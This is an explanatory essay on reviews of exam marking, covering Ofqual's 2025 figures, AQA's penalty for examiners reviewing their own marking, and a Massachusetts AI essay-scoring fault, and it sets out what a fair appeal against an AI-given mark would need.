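*Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* gives the latest official counts, which cover the summer 2025 exams. The last two rows of the table show the number of marks on single papers or pieces of coursework.

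| | GCSE | AS and A level |
|---|---|---|
| Grades awarded | 5,661,970 | 864,810 |
| Grades challenged | 243,150 (4.3%) | 58,830 (6.8%) |
| Grades raised | 58,500 | 14,130 |
| Grades lowered | 230 | 20 |
| Marks raised | 105,325 | 32,340 |
| Marks lowered | 45,840 | 15,715 |

About a quarter of challenges changed the grade, and 5.2% of all GCSE students had at least one grade changed. Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, uses these figures as evidence of how accurate marking is. That is hard to do because schools choose which scripts to challenge, which raises the share of challenges that change a grade, and the rule protecting defensible marks lowers it.

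Reviewers lowered nearly a third of the marks they changed, yet almost no grades went down. Schools' choice of which students to put forward probably explains much of this. The GCSE grade schools challenged most often was a 3, one below the 4 that students often need for further study or skilled work. A student one mark short of a 4 goes up with one extra mark, but can usually lose several without dropping to a 2. If the reviewed students had been spread evenly across grades 15 marks wide, a typical fall of two marks would have lowered the grade about 13% of the time. Thousands of GCSE grades would then have fallen instead of 230, so schools must be choosing very carefully, unless something else also protects grades from falling.

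A review of moderation can affect many students, while a review of marking helps only the student whose script the school sent back. Schools challenged 14,910 GCSE grades through only 600 reviews of moderation, which changed 2,740 of the grades.

### AQA's examiners reviewed their own marking

A review gives a second opinion only if someone else carries it out. Ofqual therefore bars examiners from reviewing answers they marked. AQA broke this rule in an estimated 53,166 reviews between 2016 and 2018, about 7% of its total, according to Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty* (October 2019). Faults in AQA's online marking system and a shortage of reviewers, especially in subjects with few candidates, caused the breaches.

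About 93% of these cases involved single anonymous answers on screen, and usually only one answer per script went back to its first marker. The reviewers had typically marked more than 6,000 answers each and were unlikely to remember any particular one. But in another 3,634 reviews, the same examiner marked and reviewed the whole script. Ofqual reasoned that a reviewer might recognise such a script, and that an outside observer could suspect them of wanting to change as little of their own marking as possible.

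Ofqual's *Monetary penalties and costs imposed on AQA* (2020) records a £350,000 fine in January 2020 for AQA's failure to run its review system properly. Ofqual found no evidence that anyone got the wrong result, but considered the failure a serious threat to public confidence. AQA also paid schools £735,570 in compensation, which covered its fees from the affected reviews and the money the failure had saved it. Ofqual's *Regulatory actions against Pearson* later proposed fining that exam board £1.2 million for similar failings that affected nearly 47,000 reviews over four years.

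Anonymity deals with a reviewer's wish to defend their own work, but an examiner who has misread the mark scheme will probably misread it the same way the second time. Repeated misreading matters more with an AI marker, which has no reputation to protect but can repeat its mistake exactly. Running the same model again is not an independent review. If it always gives the same answer the same mark, the appeal will always fail. If its marks vary, the result of the appeal depends on chance. For example, if a third of runs would give a candidate the higher grade, a candidate allowed three more runs would have about a 70% chance of getting that grade at least once.

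In 46 reviews of moderation, AQA used the original lead moderator, believing in good faith that the person who set the standard was the best one to apply it. The seller of an AI marker might also find this argument attractive. It may hold when the dispute is about what the standard is, but having lead moderators review their own work is a poor way to find out whether they made a mistake.

### The Massachusetts essays

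The 2025 failure in Massachusetts shows how a complaint can find what a check has missed. The Lowell teacher raised the problem in mid-July, and the assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, re-scored three essays. Two were off by one and two points, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a report by the news site Boston.com. (MCAS is the state's testing programme.)

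The state's education department, DESE, said that a temporary technical issue had affected about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, in 145 districts. It also described this as an average of one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Cognia investigated and had the affected essays re-scored.

People were supposed to be checking the AI's scores. A spokesperson for Massachusetts DESE told Boston.com that people also scored 10% of the essays after the AI had, to compare the two. DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* gives the same share for grades 3 to 8 and describes the checks as running throughout scoring. In grade 10, a person and the AI both score every essay.

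If the 10% was drawn at random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty essays. Chance alone would almost never bring that number below 105, and the probability of drawing none is practically zero. Any faulty essays from grade 10 would add to the total, because people score every grade 10 essay.

It is therefore puzzling that the check raised no alarm, and neither Boston.com's report nor the state's description of its scoring explains why. Rhode Island uses a version of the same tests, and Cognia's scoring operation pools the two states' answers. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* gives no agreement rates for essays, because the combination of human and machine scoring "yields no paired human–machine scores". Without pairs, nobody could have compared a person's score with the AI's. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% check that Massachusetts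 describes, and the comparison may not have taken place as the state described.

The same report describes closer checks on the people who scored short answers. Seeds made up 5% of their work, and a second scorer marked a random 10% of the answers blind. The essay engine was trained on about 2,000 human-scored essays per question, with some held back to test it. However, a test before live scoring cannot detect a technical fault that appears later.

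Even with pairs, a check can miss 140 bad scores if people look only at summary figures, because in a sample of 75,000 essays those scores would lower the agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary disagreement is much more common. On third-grade short reading answers scored from 0 to 3, two human scorers in the joint pool differed by more than one point about 3% of the time. At that rate, 75,000 essays would produce over 2,000 such gaps without any fault in the AI.

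A score of 0 against a 6 should still stand out if someone looks at the largest gaps. In New Jersey, from about 2016, a person and a machine scored each piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart, according to Government Technology. The state later moved away from scoring everything twice.

Complaints revealed the fault because even a small chance of noticing each error adds up over many errors. If each of the 1,400 wrong scores had only a 1 in 500 chance of prompting a complaint, the chance of at least one complaint would still be about 94%. The Lowell teacher also had advantages over a hired checker, such as knowing how well those pupils usually wrote. A school that saw only a list of scores would have found it much harder to notice anything wrong.

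Teachers also have very little time to read essays. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) lists 6 to 11 August, six days in the summer holidays, as a period for districts to report problems with preliminary results.

### Few people contest a mark that is too high

A pupil who got 6 but should have got 0 would probably have said nothing. The same asymmetry appears nationally in England, where challenges raised 72,630 grades and lowered 250. Schools have no reason to spend £40 to show that a student deserved a lower grade.

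Correcting only the errors that people complain about makes marks more generous overall. Suppose an AI marker gives 100 candidates five marks too many and another 100 five marks too few, so its average error is zero. If 40 of the second group complain and get their marks back, 60 candidates still have too few marks and 100 have too many. If the developer then trains the AI on the corrected marks, each correction will make it more generous.

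Tests of AI models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an evaluator passes 700 of a model's 1,000 answers, but 40 of those passes are wrong, and so are 40 of the failures. The published score of 70% is correct only because the errors happen to cancel out. The model's developer then reads the 300 failures and has the 40 mistakes corrected. Nobody reads the passes, so the 40 wrong ones stand and the score rises to 74%.

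This asymmetry helps anyone who deliberately targets an AI marker. A candidate who has gained 20 marks from a memorised passage will not ask for a review, so a year without complaints is no evidence that candidates aren't cheating. The probability that a wrong mark leads to a complaint is also unknown, so an operator who receives fewer complaints cannot tell whether the marking has improved or people have stopped bothering to complain.

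### Who could report a false pass

A wrongly awarded pass often harms someone, but usually someone who can't see the decision. For example, a candidate who narrowly misses a scholarship has reason to question the winner's mark, but sees only their own essay. In England, they also can't request a review of the winner's script, because the request has to come from the winner's school.

An employer may discover, months after the exam, that a new recruit with a good English certificate cannot write a clear letter. The employer can't know whether the AI marked generously, somebody else sat the exam or the recruit is out of practice. Even an employer who suspects the marking will probably find it easier to use a different test next time than to report the problem.

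Users of an AI model are in a better position in one respect, because they see what it produces. Suppose an evaluator judged a chatbot's medical advice safe, and the chatbot later recommends a dangerous dose to a user. The user can report the answer without knowing that the evaluator exists. If the company then gives that answer to the evaluator and it passes, the company has found a false pass and can look for others like it. This is worth doing with every serious complaint about a model, although the evidence arrives only after someone has been exposed to the harm.

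Operators can make such reports easier by accepting them from anyone, including rivals and their own staff. Publishing some of the passed answers from a benchmark would let competing developers search them for mistakes, but it would also reveal those questions to future models. Rivals may make false accusations, so a report should lead to a blind human check and never directly to a lower mark. No reporting system will catch most false passes, so operators have to look for the rest themselves by checking high marks.

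### What an appeal against an AI mark needs

Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs on 13 January that it would be "quite complex and difficult" to handle challenges to marks first given by an AI (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026). He said candidates should be able to ask why they got a mark and have a different human being look at their work. But if a person decided that the AI had got one answer wrong, that would raise a question about everyone else marked by the same algorithms: "Are they all wrong, even if they have not asked for a review?"

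Answering that question requires good records. The operator should keep each answer exactly as the AI received it, along with the mark, any written reasons, the time, the instructions and the model version. AQA, for example, had deleted its older data under its normal retention policy. It could count the affected on-screen reviews exactly for 2018, but could only estimate them for 2016 and 2017 by assuming that the same proportion had gone wrong each year.

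The operator can tell a consistent fault from random variation by re-marking the answer several times with the version of the model that gave the original mark. If the AI now gives a sensible mark, the original error may have come from random variation or a temporary fault, so the operator should check other answers marked at about the same time. These runs help to diagnose the problem, but they should not decide the appeal.

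A person has to review each appealed answer, and should mark it before seeing the AI's mark. The reviewer should not have checked the answer already, and should gain nothing from a low number of successful appeals. English schools asked for reviews of 2.9% of papers and coursework entries in 2025. At that rate, 10,000 essays would bring 290 appeals, which would take less than 15 hours to mark at three minutes each. However, candidates might well appeal more often against a machine's mark.

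It is less obvious how much the new mark should count. The English test protects an examiner's reasonable judgement, but if only an AI has marked the work, there is no human judgement to protect. But always using the new mark would reward candidates for appealing. Suppose the AI correctly gives an essay 9, one mark below a grade boundary, and human marks vary around the right mark with a standard deviation of 2. A new human mark would move the essay into the higher grade about 40% of the time.

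If the human mark replaced the AI's only when they were at least three marks apart, about 11% of such candidates would move up by luck. But a candidate whom the AI had marked two marks too low would often get no correction. A sensible compromise is to correct any specific mistake the human marker can identify, however small, and to ask for a second blind mark when the marks differ widely but the marker can't identify a mistake.

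When an appeal succeeds, the operator should check whether other cases have the same problem. AQA did not do this after a 2017 appeal revealed that the same principal examiner had marked and reviewed a Classical Civilisation script, or after a 2018 appeal revealed the same fault in Music. Each time, AQA had the chief examiner look at the work, confirmed the mark and upheld the appeal on procedural grounds. It did not tell Ofqual, which discovered the problem through its own inquiries in September 2018.

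A high success rate for reviews of one exam paper should also prompt a wider search for errors. In 2025, schools had 7.8% of the entries for one AQA GCSE economics paper reviewed. Of those reviews, 76% changed the mark, compared with 17% for AQA's first English language paper. The other 92% of economics scripts may contain many similar errors, even though schools picked the scripts most likely to have been mismarked.

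With an AI marker, people can start looking for similar errors before anyone knows the cause. If an essay goes from 0 to 6 on appeal, they can read every other full-length essay that got a zero. If the cause is known, software can look for answers that share it. The look-back rule applies here too. NZQA's *Automated text scoring results* (2025) explains that in New Zealand's machine-marked writing assessment, people marked both of a student's pieces if either met the criteria for human marking. An operator could also have people check a candidate's other answers after an appeal, since a fault that affected one may have affected others.

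To answer Bauckham's question, one mistake does not make all the other marks wrong, but the operator must then find out which others are wrong. Candidates who never complained should have their marks corrected too, especially as some schools can afford to challenge more marks than others. The operator should also check high-scoring answers, because the same fault may have raised some marks, and nobody will appeal against those.
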